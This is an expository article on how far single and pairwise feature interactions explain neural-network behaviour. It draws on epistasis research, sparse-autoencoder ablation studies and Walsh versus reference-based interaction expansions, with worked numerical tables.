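# How far pairwise interactions explain learned features in neural networks, with lessons from epistasis research

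## Features, interactions and epistasis: the background

A feature interaction is the part of the joint effect of several features that their separate effects do not account for. Interactions matter when someone explains a neural network's output by listing the input properties that influenced it and how much each one raised or lowered the score. Such a list predicts what happens when several features change together only if their effects add up. Sometimes they do, sometimes a correction for each pair is enough, and sometimes three or more features have a joint effect that pairwise corrections do not capture. Geneticists, who call interaction *epistasis*, have argued over the same possibilities for genes and mutations since the early 1900s, and they have data of a kind that people who study networks seldom collect.

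### Learned features and the sums built on them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each layer represents each token by a long list of numbers, called an activation. A learned feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a single unit of the network, that stands for some property of the input, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. Nobody labels these directions during training, so researchers have to find them afterwards. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

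The SAE works in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation h and produces one number zᵢ for each feature in the dictionary, with nearly all of these numbers at zero. Its decoder multiplies each zᵢ by a fixed direction dᵢ and adds the results, so that, apart from a constant and some error,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

For any input, the researcher then has a short list of active features and the exact contribution, zᵢdᵢ, of each feature to the reconstructed activation.

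The decoder adds up feature contributions, but this does not guarantee that the features' effects on behaviour also add. If removing one feature lowers the score by 2 and removing another lowers it by 3, removing both may not lower it by 5. As Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) point out in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, the sum holds for the activation, which the remaining layers of the network then turn into an output. They prove that single effects add exactly if those layers amount to a weighted sum plus a constant over the activations in the test. Otherwise, one has to measure the combined effect. In their main experiments, they take the 16 most active features at one layer and token position and subtract the contributions of some of them. They leave everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to rebuild, then run the rest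 of the network and record one number.

That number is the *response*, and each of the 16 features is a *component*, meaning anything a tester can switch between two states. Besides SAE features, components can be pieces of the input, training examples or attention heads, which move information between token positions. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to all three.

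Many popular explanation methods give one score per component. LIME fits a linear model around one input, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the components. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, note that none of the most popular methods accounts for the shared importance of groups. SHAP's rule forces the scores to sum to the prediction for the input being explained, however strongly the components interact, so the sum is not evidence that the effects are additive. Using the same scores to predict other combinations means assuming that the interactions are small.

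### Interaction and order

An example of the arithmetic comes from the PDZ domain, a small protein module that binds the tail of another protein, called its ligand. *The context-dependence of mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2015) analyses three mutations, two in the domain (G330T and H372A) and one in the ligand (T-2F), using the measured binding energy of all eight combinations. Lower energy means tighter binding. The last two columns of the table give predictions made by adding up effects measured relative to the unmutated domain and ligand.

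| Mutations present | Measured (kcal/mol) | Single effects only | Single effects and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −8.17 | | |
| G330T | −7.58 | | |
| H372A | −6.13 | | |
| T-2F | −5.96 | | |
| G330T, H372A | −6.24 | −5.54 | |
| G330T, T-2F | −7.70 | −5.37 | |
| H372A, T-2F | −7.67 | −3.92 | |
| all three | −8.45 | −3.33 | −10.11 |

Take G330T and T-2F. Alone, G330T weakens binding by 0.59 and T-2F weakens it by 2.21. Together they ought to weaken it by 2.80, and in fact they weaken it by 0.47. The interaction is the difference, −2.33 kcal/mol, which at the temperature of the experiment is a factor of about 55 in binding strength. Writing y for the response, with a 1 for each mutation that is present and a 0 for each that is absent,

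interaction = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

We can also describe this as a change in the effect of a single mutation, G330T, which slightly harms binding to the original ligand but clearly helps binding to the mutated one.

Words in a sentence can interact in the same way. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The components are the words, each either visible or masked, and the response is the model's raw score for "this review is positive". Masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative. Methods that score one word at a time assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although neither word seems positive on its own.

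For example, suppose the score is +2 with both words visible, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and +1 with neither. Hiding either word in the full sentence lowers the score, so both words look positive, but adding either word when both are masked also lowers the score, so both look negative. The praise comes from the two words together. Their interaction is 2 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = +6, which is larger than any single-word effect and is the same from both starting points.

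The *order* of an interaction is the number of components in it. Single effects are first-order, pairs are second-order, and geneticists call interactions among three or more components higher-order epistasis. The last row of the table gives an example. Adding the three single effects and the three pair corrections to the starting energy predicts −10.11 kcal/mol for the triple mutant, but the measured value is −8.45. The difference of 1.66 kcal/mol is the third-order interaction, and a model that leaves it out would overestimate the binding strength by a factor of about 17.

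A third-order interaction also means that how two components interact depends on the state of a third. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports a clear example from another protein, in which two mutations reinforce each other when a third site holds the amino acid isoleucine, but the sign of their interaction flips when that site holds tyrosine or tryptophan.

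Poelwijk and colleagues warn that higher-order interactions can exist even when there are no pairwise ones. For example, a response may change only when three particular components are all on. Measured from the state with everything off, every single-component effect and every pairwise interaction is then zero, and the whole effect is third order.

Tsang and colleagues use a broader definition, under which two features interact if their effects fail to add in at least one state of the other features. Any interaction among three features then implies an interaction between every pair of them. This doesn't contradict the definition of a pair term, which measures the failure to add in one chosen state or, for the Walsh coefficients in a later section, averaged over all states.

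### From pea flowers to complete tables

William Bateson and Reginald Punnett discovered gene interaction before it had a name. Phillips (1998), in *The Language of Gene Interaction*, dates the discovery to their work on chicken combs, published in 1905. Their work on pea flowers, described in *Clinical Implications of Digenic Inheritance and Epistasis in Primary Immunodeficiency Disorders*, is a simpler example. Crossing white-flowered plants gave purple offspring, and crossing those offspring gave purple and white plants in a ratio of 9 to 7. The explanation, which came later, is that two enzymes work one after the other to make the purple pigment, and a plant needs a working copy of the gene for each. Three quarters of the second generation have a working copy of the first gene and three quarters have one of the second, so 9/16 have both. The other 7/16 lack one or both enzymes, so their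 flowers are white.

Bateson coined "epistasis" in 1909 for cases where one gene masks the effect of another. Fisher's *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918) used "epistacy" more broadly, for any departure from the sum of two genes' effects. The broader sense is the one that carries over to networks.

The study of feature interactions in machine learning also goes back to R. A. Fisher. Tsang and colleagues trace it through his two-way analysis of variance (1925), which tests whether two factors combine additively, and his case for factorial experiments, which try every combination of the factors. Fisher argued that an experiment investigating one question at a time, as many researchers then thought best, can never reveal an interaction.

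For most of the century, geneticists worked with pairs. According to *Evolutionary interplay between structure, energy and epistasis in the coat protein*, the usual assumption is that higher-order terms are weaker or even negligible. Testing this properly requires measuring every combination of a set of mutations. In 1990, Bruce Malcolm and colleagues were the first to do this for a set of point mutations, using the enzyme lysozyme from game birds. Two natural forms of the enzyme differ at three sites, so they built the six intermediate versions and measured the melting temperature of all eight.

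By 2013 there were enough of these tables to compare. In *Should evolutionary geneticists worry about higher-order epistasis?*, Weinreich, Lan and colleagues (2013) computed interactions of every order in 14 systems, each with data for all combinations of three to seven mutations (8 to 128 variants). In almost every system, the average higher-order interaction was at least as large as the average pairwise one, and they concluded that evolutionary geneticists should worry about higher-order epistasis.

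Weinreich and colleagues also asked whether the higher-order interactions had consequences. Five mutations in a bacterial enzyme together raise resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000-fold. They can arise in 120 different sequences, but resistance rises at every step in only 18. If the mutations' effects were additive, it would rise at every step in all 120. When the researchers rebuilt the table by adding one order of interaction at a time, the number of sequences with a rise at every step fell almost linearly, so each order mattered about as much as the last.

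That verdict was not final, because Weinreich and colleagues had not accounted for measurement error, and a nonlinear measurement scale can make mutations appear to interact. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* corrected for both problems and still attributed an average of 12.7% of the variation to interactions among three or more mutations. It warns, however, that researchers had measured and published the datasets it used because they looked interesting. How much variation these higher-order interactions explain in proteins remains disputed.

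This literature is useful to someone studying a network because its complete tables can be used to test *pairwise truncation*, which describes a response by single effects and pairs only and drops every higher order. With a complete table, one can use the truncated description to predict every combination and compare each prediction with a measurement. Network studies mostly work from samples. On each prompt, Ma and colleagues measure 384 of the 65,536 possible combinations of their 16 features, or about 0.6% of the table, using 256 to fit the model and 128 to test it. This sample could miss effects that occur in only a few of the other combinations.

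### Why stop at pairs

The main reason for stopping at pairwise interactions is the number of terms. A set of n components has n single effects, n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples. Across all orders, there are 2ⁿ terms, including the constant.

| | 16 components | 16,384 components |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 16 | 16,384 |
| Pairs | 120 | about 134 million |
| Triples | 560 | about 733 billion |
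| Constant, singles and pairs | 137 | about 134 million |
| All orders | 65,536 | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ |

With 16 components, 256 measurements are enough to fit the 137 coefficients of a pairwise model, but not the 697 of a model that includes triples, unless one assumes in advance that most of those are zero. Even a modest SAE dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Ma and colleagues make the test manageable by restricting it to the features active on one prompt, so their results hold only for that prompt and those features.

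Higher-order interactions are also harder to measure. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* points out that estimating an interaction of order n takes 2ⁿ measured variants (four for a pair, eight for a triple), and that the estimation error grows with the order. A person can also view a pairwise model as a table with one row and one column per component, or as a diagram with lines between components, but there is no comparable picture for triples.

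None of this is evidence that higher-order interactions are small. There is some reason to hope they are in networks, since Butler and colleagues find that relatively few interactions are influential and that these typically involve only a small number of components, though that number can be more than two. When GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, kept failing a modified trolley problem, their method identified an interaction among four words (two instances of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"). Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate from 92% to near zero. This result shows that the four words mattered together, but it does not by itself show how badly a model with every pairwise interaction among them would have done.

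A pairwise description raises two questions that people often confuse. The first is how much of the response's variation lies beyond pairs. The answer is a fraction that depends on which combinations one counts. The second is whether that remaining variation matters, and answering it requires knowing what the description will be used for.

In protein data, models limited to single effects and pairwise interactions can predict fitness well but fail to predict evolutionary paths. In the tables behind *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, dropping all interactions above pairs left predicted fitness within 15% of the true values in four datasets, and within 2.5% in the best of them. Yet low-order models could not describe which sequences of mutations evolution would be likely to follow in any of the datasets. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, part of a dispute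 over 20 protein datasets, accepts that single effects and pairs explain almost all the variation in some of them, but maintains that higher-order interactions can still shape which evolutionary routes are open.

In the virus coat protein studied in *Evolutionary interplay*, the interactions of orders two to five are similar in size, so the higher-order ones are not negligible. For some variants, however, they cancel the pairwise ones, and the energy looks nearly additive. Ignoring all the interactions would therefore cause little error in predicting the energy of those variants.

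## Choosing the components, their off state and the combinations to test

A network has an interaction order only relative to a test. Whoever runs the test must first choose which components to switch, what "off" does to the network, what else to hold fixed, and how often each component is on. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter, using a program simple enough to understand completely. The program reads a string of the letters A, B and C and detects every A followed directly by a B. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and labels the directions in the activations that hold each variable.

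Erramilli ran all 243 possible inputs and tried to predict the detector's value from each of two lists of components in turn. With the list that includes the compiler's own "A followed by B" variable, single effects predict the detector perfectly. With the list that contains only the current and previous letters, single effects explain about half of the variation. Adding pairs explains the rest, through the product of "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B".

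If each letter turns up a third of the time, the detector is on at 1/9 of the positions and its variance is 8/81. The best sum of single effects accounts for half of that variance, 4/81, and the product accounts for the other half. The program is the same whichever list of components is used, so the computation can correctly be called first-order with one list and second-order with the other.

### Words, heads and rotated features

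Components can be coarse or fine. Besides the words of a review, Kang and colleagues use the sentences of encyclopedia articles, whole documents and patches of an image. Coarser components hide the effects and interactions of their parts. If the components were sentences, the interaction between "never" and "fails" would be counted as part of one sentence's effect.

In *ProxySPEX* (2025), Butler and colleagues look for interactions among training images and among attention heads. They remove an image by retraining the model without it, and a head by cancelling its contribution as the model runs. On a set of history questions, they found that heads in early layers contributed largely independently, while later heads interacted more, mostly with others in the same layer. Testing only early heads would have made the model look close to additive.

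With SAE features there are no compiler labels to say which directions are the right ones. Ma and colleagues therefore ask whether the SAE's directions combine more simply than arbitrary mixtures of them. On each prompt, they place the 16 selected contributions side by side as the columns of a matrix D and replace D with DQ. Here Q is a random orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles), restricted so that the 16 new columns still add up to the same total. With only three contributions δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, one permitted choice has

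−⅓δ₁ + ⅔δ₂ + ⅔δ₃

as its first new component, and the other two follow the same pattern with the minus sign on δ₂ or δ₃. All three together still make δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃.

The rotated components span the same subspace, and the rest of the activation and the later layers are unchanged. Turning all the components on, or all of them off, gives the same activation as with the original components. The combinations in between give different activations, but if each component is on half the time, these have the same average and covariance as the originals, because DQQᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ. So on average, the rotated test does not push the activation further from its usual value than the original test does.

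Ma and colleagues drew eight rotations for each of 100 prompts in 18 settings (three models, six behaviours). For each, they estimated the first-order residual, which is the share of the response's variation that a sum of single effects does not predict on held-out combinations. The median residual was lower for the SAE features than for the rotations in all 18 settings. The table shows six of these settings.

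| Setting | SAE features | Rotations | Prompts where the SAE beats the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, pronoun preference | 0.024 | 0.141 | 98% |
| Mistral-7B, subject-verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, greater-than | 0.063 | 0.178 | 100% |
| Gemma-3 4B, simple copying | 0.041 | 0.083 | 98% |
| Gemma-3 4B, indirect object | 0.021 | 0.024 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, greater-than | 0.065 | 0.066 | 54% |

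The last two rows are near ties. In each of the other 16 settings, the SAE features did better than the median rotation on at least 87% of prompts. The advantage also held at other depths, in all 33 combinations of model, behaviour and layer that Ma and colleagues compared.

This is good evidence that SAE features are not arbitrary coordinates, but weaker evidence that they are the best ones, because a random mixture of 16 features is easy to beat and another dictionary might give a smaller residual. The Mistral agreement result matters most for judging claims about interaction order, because the same subspace of the same network, on the same prompts, looks 98% additive in one set of coordinates and 88% additive in another.

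### What "off" does to the network

Researchers usually turn off a word by replacing it with a mask token. They often turn off a head or another internal component by setting its output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, because nothing about training makes it neutral. The alternatives it lists include the component's average output over some reference inputs, its output on an altered prompt, and a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss.

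Setting components to zero can even put a network into a state that never otherwise occurs. One version of Erramilli's A-then-B program stores "true" and "false" in separate coordinates, exactly one of which is normally on. Setting both to zero made the program's output worse than a constant guess (an R² of −0.51), which Erramilli attributes to the ablation itself.

The off value also changes the interactions one finds. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give a small example with two inputs, p = 3 and q = 4, and the response

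f = w(p − 2)(q − 3)

With both inputs on, f equals w. If off means p = 2 and q = 3, turning off either input makes the response zero, so the only term is a pair interaction of size w. If off means 1 for both, the same function splits differently:

| | Off is p = 2, q = 3 | Off is p = 1, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 2w |
| Effect of p | 0 | −4w |
| Effect of q | 0 | −3w |
| Pair interaction | w | 6w |
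| Sum, with both on | w | w |

The pair term is w times the product of the distances that the two switches move their inputs, which is 1 × 1 in one column and 2 × 3 in the other. Ren and colleagues prove the general version for products of any number of inputs. A product of five inputs, three of which have the wrong off value, can split into eight terms: one of second order, three of third, three of fourth and one of fifth. A badly chosen off state can therefore make a high-order computation look partly low-order.

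No standard choice avoids this. Ren and colleagues measured how much of the original interactions survived masking and how many new ones appeared, relative to the originals, with lower scores being better. On handwritten digits, an off value of zero scored 1.17 and the mean scored 0.30. On small colour photographs the ranking reversed, with zero scoring 0.66 and the mean 0.80. They propose learning the off values that give the simplest explanation. That is reasonable if the aim is a short explanation, but a low interaction count obtained this way is not independent evidence that the network is simple, because the off values were chosen to produce it.

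Even swapping the labels "on" and "off" can change the apparent interaction order. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves that an OR relation becomes an AND relation under the swap. Suppose the response is 1 if at least one of three backup components is on. Starting with all three off, each single effect is +1, each pair interaction is −1 and the triple interaction is +1. Starting with all three on, the response doesn't change until the last one is removed, so the only effect is a third-order term of −1. Walsh coefficients average over all states, which removes this dependence on the starting point, but they still depend on what "off" does to the network.

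Erramilli compared two off states in GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of attention heads with their averages or with zero. The comparison used three groups of heads that affect how the model finishes sentences like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to". One group copies the right name, another acts as a backup, and a third suppresses names that earlier heads have copied. Both off states gave the same ranking of the three pair interactions, and the largest was similar, at 1.83 logits (units of the model's raw score) with averages and 1.68 with zeros. But the third-order interaction, the part left over after all the pairs, nearly doubled, from 0.32 with averages to 0.60 with zeros.

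### Two ways to remove an SAE feature

Ma and colleagues start from the original activation h and subtract the contribution δᵢ of every selected feature that is off. With S for the set of features left on,

h(S) = h − (sum of δᵢ over the selected features not in S)

The obvious alternative is to rebuild the activation from the retained features alone:

h(S) = (sum of δᵢ over the features in S)

Both versions add the same retained contributions to a fixed remainder. With subtraction, the remainder is everything in h except the 16 selected features. It includes the SAE's reconstruction error, which therefore stays the same in every combination, and turning on all 16 features gives back exactly h. With rebuilding, the remainder is zero, so turning on all 16 features gives the model only a partial reconstruction, and none of the combinations gives it the original activation.

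*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds that a linear function of the original activation explains a large fraction of the SAE's error, so the error isn't just random noise. Since the later layers are nonlinear, discarding it can change both each feature's effect and how features interact. It would also spoil comparisons between SAEs, because each one leaves a different error and the tests would start from different activations. Subtraction, however, doesn't measure how the 16 selected features interact with the unselected features or the error.

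### Turning a component half off

A component can also be turned partly off, and how far it is turned off can matter more than anything discussed so far. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) studied DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in masked stretches of DNA. The components were rows of a weight matrix, each of which produces one number in a layer's output, and the response was the increase in the model's loss on 256 stretches of the human genome.

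Setting one row to zero raised the loss by 0.0218 and setting another to zero raised it by 0.0064, so anyone testing rows one at a time would have passed over both. Setting both to zero raised the loss by 2.0400, an interaction of +2.0118. When the researchers halved the two rows instead, the interaction was +0.0528, about 38 times smaller. If the interaction were proportional to the product of the two reductions, halving both rows would have left a quarter of it, about 0.50.

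Weaker interventions often look more additive, because a smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each contribution, the first-order residual fell in eight of nine settings. But half strength is not always weak enough for this approximation to hold. In a set of ten DNABERT-2 rows that included this pair, an additive model predicted held-out combinations slightly worse at half strength (R² of 0.52) than at full strength (0.58). Adding pairs raised R² to 0.89 at half strength and 0.79 at full strength. The size of the interaction changed with strength, but the same two rows had the largest pair coefficient at both strengths.

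The right dose depends on the planned change. Someone who plans to delete both rows needs a measurement at full strength, while someone who plans to scale them down needs one at the strength they will use.

### What stays fixed, and how often each component is on

A component can look unimportant because the test leaves a substitute in place. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) gives an example from models that estimate how well a heart pumps from a 32-frame ultrasound clip. Blanking out the ventricle in the two expert-annotated frames changed the prediction no more than blanking out a control region. Blanking it out in every frame showed that the model does use the ventricle and had been recovering the information from the other 30 frames.

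Geneticists face the same problem when they hold part of a protein constant. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* examines ten sites in an antibody by fixing one in its natural or mutated state and varying the other nine. Ruggedness, here the extent to which a mutation's effect changes with the other mutations present, often differed considerably between the two states of the fixed site, most of all for sites 50 and 53. A study that left out site 53 and varied only the other nine would have measured ruggedness for just one of that site's two states.

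Researchers may also freeze parts of a network's computation. Some circuit-tracing methods hold attention patterns constant so that direct effects between features are linear on a given prompt. Additivity in such a test results from the freezing and is weak evidence of what happens when attention can change. Averaging over prompts can also hide interactions. Erramilli warns that the average can mix distinct mechanisms and describe none of them. If two components reinforce each other on half the prompts and cancel equally strongly on the rest, their average interaction would be zero.

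Most of the tests above turn each component on half the time, which makes every combination equally likely but tests few near the network's normal state. With 16 features, only 137 of the 65,536 combinations, or 0.2%, have two or fewer features off. If each feature is on three quarters of the time, about 20% of the combinations sampled have two or fewer off. Ma and colleagues repeated nine of their settings at that rate, and including pairwise interactions still improved the ranking of combinations in all nine.

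The rate changes the shares even when the function stays the same. If a response needs two components to be on together, the pair term carries a third of its variation when each is on half the time, but only a seventh when each is on three quarters of the time. (Conjunctions of many components raise a harder problem, since they may hardly ever occur in the sample.)

The weighting behind SHAP instead favours combinations with almost all components on or almost all off. With 16 components, about a third of the weight goes to combinations with exactly one component on or exactly one off, which make up 0.05% of all combinations. The weighting also makes the components' states correlated, so, as Ma and colleagues point out, the variation no longer splits into a separate share for each order of interaction.

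### How the choice of mutations shapes the answer

Geneticists face selection bias because even thousands of measured variants cover very little of what is possible. A common design takes an ancestral protein and an evolved one that differ by M mutations, then measures all 2ᴹ combinations of those mutations. In *Mutation choice biases the structure of empirical fitness landscapes*, Brooks, Desai and Carlson (2026) tested how the choice of mutations affects the results, using mathematical models of landscapes with known interactions. In most of the models, taking mutations from an adaptive path inflated the share of variation explained by lower-order effects. It also made more evolutionary routes look open than a random set of mutations would. A likely reason is that selection had kept each mutation because it worked well with the earlier ones. Choosing the most beneficial or most harmful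 mutations also distorted the results, but differently.

A complete table can therefore still give a biased picture of the wider landscape. In real proteins, the choice of mutations affects some conclusions more than others. *An experimental assay of the interactions of amino acids from orthologous sequences* tested the yeast protein His3 with amino acids that other species carry at the same positions. Combining them lowered fitness much more slowly than combining random mutations does. In both cases, though, the dominant interaction was of the same kind, with combinations doing more harm than the single effects would predict.

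Network researchers also select which components to test. Ma and colleagues take the most active features on each prompt. In Gemma-3 1B, taking 20 features instead of 6 raised the first-order residual on the greater-than task from 0.046 to 0.087. The bias from this selection may not run in the same direction as in proteins, because a feature's activity on a prompt is not much like a mutation's survival under selection.

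The choice of components can change which interaction a test finds. Tzanakakis and colleagues ranked the rows in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, by how extreme their activations were. Removing the top two together raised the loss by 773%, somewhat more than the 701% expected from their separate effects. Removing the fourth-ranked row alone raised the loss by 287%, but removing it together with the second-ranked row raised the loss by only 2%. Testing only the top two rows would have shown mild reinforcement and missed this almost complete cancellation.

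## Splitting a response into orders

Once a tester has fixed the components, their off state and the combinations to count, the data are one response for each combination. To divide the variation in these responses among single effects, pairs and higher orders, the tester must also choose between two standard ways to measure an interaction. One starts from a single chosen state, such as the unmasked prompt, and the other averages over all states of the other components. Each set of terms can be converted exactly into the other, but a component's effect can be positive in one set and negative in the other. Only the averaged terms give each order its own share of the variance.

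### Averaging over every state

Write xᵢ = +1 when component i is on and xᵢ = −1 when it is off. Any response of three components then has the form

y = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₁₂x₁x₂ + c₁₃x₁x₃ + c₂₃x₂x₃ + c₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃

The formula has eight coefficients for eight combinations, so it can reproduce any table exactly. With n components it has 2ⁿ terms, one for each group of components. The c's are the Walsh coefficients, which computer scientists call Fourier coefficients. Each one is the average, over all combinations, of the response times the matching product of signs. For example, c₁₃ is the average of y·x₁x₃.

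This works because the products are uncorrelated when every combination counts equally. For example, multiplying x₁ by x₁x₃ gives x₃, because x₁² is always 1, and x₃ averages to zero because it is +1 in half of the combinations and −1 in the other half. When any two different products are multiplied, the components they share drop out and at least one component is left over. Switching that component reverses the sign, so the combinations cancel in pairs. A product multiplied by itself is always 1, so averaging y·x₁x₃ removes every term in the expansion except c₁₃.

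The cancellation also gives the variance. The constant c₀ is the mean response. Subtract it, square what remains and average, and all the cross terms disappear:

variance = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + c₁₂² + c₁₃² + c₂₃² + c₁₂₃²

The variance share of an order is the sum of its squared coefficients divided by this total.

Greene (2023) works through a small example in *A Primer for the Walsh transform*. In the table, 100 means that only the first component is on. The last two columns give the expansion's predictions, first with only the constant and single effects, then with the pairs added.

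| Combination | Response | Single effects only | Single effects and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100 | 104.75 | 99.625 |
| 100 | 77 | 72.5 | 77.375 |
| 010 | 115 | 120 | 115.375 |
| 001 | 113 | 108.5 | 113.375 |
| 110 | 93 | 87.75 | 92.625 |
| 101 | 72 | 76.25 | 71.625 |
| 011 | 129 | 123.75 | 128.625 |
| 111 | 86 | 91.5 | 86.375 |

The mean is 98.125. The four responses with the first component on add up to 328 and the four with it off add up to 457, so c₁ = (328 − 457)/8 = −16.125. The other two single coefficients are 7.625 and 1.875. The coefficient for components 1 and 3 together is −4.875, and the other two pairs have −0.125 each. The triple coefficient is −0.375. The squares of the single coefficients account for 93.07% of the variance, and adding the squares of the pair coefficients brings the total to 99.96%. Greene gets the same two figures as the R² of ordinary regressions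 and suggests that most practitioners could skip the Walsh algebra and run a regression with interaction terms.

A Walsh coefficient is smaller than the effect it describes. Switching a component from off to on changes xᵢ by 2, so its average effect is 2cᵢ, and the average interaction among k components is 2ᵏ times their coefficient. In some papers, the coefficient already includes this factor. In others, including Greene's, "on" is −1, which reverses the sign of every odd-order coefficient. Comparing numbers from two papers therefore requires checking both conventions.

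The factor of 2ᵏ also means that a large high-order interaction can account for a small share of the variance. In the PDZ binding energies that Poelwijk and colleagues analyse, single effects account for 14% of the variance and pairs for 80%. The three-way interaction is large, at 1.66 kcal/mol, but its coefficient is 1.66/8, or about 0.21, and it accounts for only 5% of the variance.

These shares apply when each component is on half the time. If each is instead on with probability p, independently of the others, products of the x's are correlated. Replacing each xᵢ with (sᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p)), where sᵢ is 1 for on and 0 for off, makes the products uncorrelated again, and the squares of the new coefficients add up to the new variance.

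Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, let each component take a random value between off and on, and use the same formula of products to calculate the response at in-between values. A coefficient c of order k then contributes c²/3ᵏ to the variance, so higher orders shrink the most. In Greene's table, single effects' share of the variance would rise from 93.1% to 97.6%.

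### Starting from one state

The alternative is to code off as 0 and on as 1:

y = g₀ + g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + g₃s₃ + g₁₂s₁s₂ + g₁₃s₁s₃ + g₂₃s₂s₃ + g₁₂₃s₁s₂s₃

Now g₀ is the response with everything off, g₃ is the effect of switching on component 3 alone, and g₁₃ is the pair interaction with component 2 off. These are the reference-based terms. To compute the term for a group T, take the response of every subset of T, with every other component off, and add them up with alternating signs:

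g(T) = sum over subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) y(S)

where |T| is the number of components in T. Biochemists know this calculation as a mutant cycle, mathematicians call it the Möbius transform, and game theorists call its terms Harsanyi dividends. Papers on neural networks use all three vocabularies for the same numbers.

The choice of starting state can matter a lot, even in a table as simple as Greene's. The first two columns below give the effect of switching on one component, or the interaction between several, when all the other components are off and when they are all on. The third column averages that effect or interaction over every state of the other components, and equals the Walsh coefficient multiplied by 2ᵏ.

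| Term | Others off | Others on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | −23 | −43 | −32.25 |
| Component 2 | +15 | +14 | +15.25 |
| Component 3 | +13 | −7 | +3.75 |
| Pair 1, 2 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pair 1, 3 | −18 | −21 | −19.5 |
| Pair 2, 3 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Triple | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Component 3 changes the response by +13 when the other two components are off, by −5 and +14 when only one of them is on, and by −7 when both are on. Its average effect, +3.75, is not close to any of these. The sign of the effect depends on component 1, so the pair of 1 and 3 matters. Similarly, the PDZ mutation G330T weakens binding in the natural protein and ligand but strengthens it by 0.51 kcal/mol on average over the states of the other two mutations.

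To convert from one set of terms to the other, one sums over all the groups that contain the group of interest. With "on" coded as +1,

c(S) = sum over groups T containing S of g(T)/2^|T|

g(T) = 2^|T| × (sum over groups S containing T of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) c(S))

For component 3, the first formula gives 13/2 + (−18 + 1)/4 − 3/8 = 1.875, as before. Grabisch and Labreuche derive both formulas using the opposite sign convention.

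A response can have one term in one expansion and many in the other. If y is 1 when all three components are on and 0 otherwise, the only reference-based term is the triple, but all eight Walsh coefficients equal 1/8. The single effects together account for three sevenths of the variance, the pairs for another three sevenths, and the triple for one seventh. A three-way XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of components is on and 0 otherwise, has only a constant and a triple in the Walsh expansion but seven reference-based terms: +1 for each component, −2 for each pair and +4 for the triple. Anyone who claims that a network has few interactions, or only low-order ones, therefore has to specify which expansion they mean.

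People disagree about which set of terms to call the interactions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that the reference-based terms are the only complete accounting that meets four conditions. The most relevant condition here is that a group has no interaction if changing its members has no effect while everything else is at the baseline. This is natural if the baseline represents absence, but less so if the baseline is one state among many, because two components that interact only when a third is on would count as having no pair interaction.

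Poelwijk and colleagues prefer the averaged terms for describing a system as a whole, since a single starting state may be unusual. But the average depends on which components the tester varies. If component 1 were permanently on in Greene's table, the average effect of component 3 would be −6 instead of +3.75. Reference-based terms do not change when the study adds another component, as long as that component was already off in the reference.

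The intended use can determine which terms to choose. Someone who plans to remove two or three features from an otherwise normal prompt needs terms measured from the state with every feature on. Predicting responses across all combinations of features requires terms averaged over those combinations.

### Fits that agree while their coefficients differ

People usually fit a model with only the lower orders instead of calculating every term. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) shows that the ±1 and 0/1 models then predict the same response for every combination, as long as both are fitted by least squares to the same data and stop at the same order. This holds even when measurements are noisy and some combinations are missing.

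The two codings are related by sᵢ = (xᵢ + 1)/2. Substituting this into a product of two s's gives a constant, two single terms and one product of two x's, so every pairwise model in one coding is also a pairwise model in the other. Least squares finds the pairwise model closest to the data, so it gives the same fit in both codings.

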